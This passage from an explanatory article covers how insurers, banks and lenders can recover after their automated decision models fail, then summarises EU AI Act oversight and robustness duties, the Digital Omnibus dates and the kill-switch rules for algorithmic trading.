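If the insurer releases all 7,200 held claims at once, new claims time out behind them and join the backlog, and retries can then prolong the overload. The insurer should release the held claims at a fixed rate below its spare capacity and pause when response times rise.

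Waiting times also depend on the order in which the model processes claims. If it processes the oldest first, a claim that arrives just after the recovery waits 144 minutes. If it processes new claims first, they get prompt answers, but some held claims wait up to 12 hours more. An insurer might put urgent claims ahead of both. It should also refresh the data for each held claim before scoring it, and drop claims that an employee has already settled.

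Operators need to review the cases that the service let through before it is too late to act on them. The bank can start with the 80 flagged payments, beginning with large purchases that the shop hasn't yet shipped. Reviewing the rest in order of arrival would waste most of the analysts' time.

Refused customers are easier to forget because they cause no losses that the bank can see. The bank can tell them that a technical fault caused the refusal and that they can try again. A lender can reopen the applications itself, so applicants don't have to discover the mistake.

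Default refusals during an outage can also cause wrong decisions afterwards. If a fraud model treats recent declines as a sign of fraud, a customer whose card was declined three times during the outage may be refused again once the model is back. The bank should mark default refusals so that neither the current model nor its replacement treats them as evidence about the customer.

### What European law requires

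The European Union's AI Act places extensive requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people who oversee such a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text with the changes made in July 2026.

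Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a fallback is optional. *Recital 75* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies occur. Interruption suits a machine that is harmless when it stops, but it helps less with a device such as an insulin pump, because stopping it can harm the patient.

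*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15. In practice, the phrase "as resilient as possible" gives an operator no figure to test against. Other articles require providers to test against metrics and thresholds they have set in advance, to build in automatic logging, and to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A provider could test and record its default actions under these duties, but the articles don't mention timeouts or undecided cases.

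None of these requirements applies to high-risk systems yet. The amendments that postponed them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets two new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
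| AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Annex III exempts fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring, so the lender's model would be covered but the bank's fraud check probably wouldn't. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The technical standards are late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared as of October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

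Trading firms already have a more specific duty. Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's securities regulator, explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw the orders, though the firm may use more than one piece of software to do it. ESMA also mentions gradual procedures, because a sudden mass withdrawal can disturb a market.

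ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) calls it good practice for firms to consider new tests whenever they change their kill-switch logic or retrain a machine-learning component. Firms should also show that their systems can handle twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The briefing is not binding, but the regulation itself requires stress tests.

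Neither the AI Act's provisions nor the trading rule specifies which default an operator should choose. Article 14 doesn't define a "safe state" for a decision. A lender that has stopped its model could refuse, approve or hold the waiting applications. The FDA's guidance for medical devices comes closer to specifying a default, giving a predetermined treatment level as an example.

The trading rule requires firms to be able to cancel orders but lets them decide when to do so. It also covers only unexecuted orders. Suppose an algorithm has bought €500,000 of shares and has an open order to sell them. Cancelling all open orders would leave the firm holding the shares. A 2% fall in the price would then cost it €10,000.
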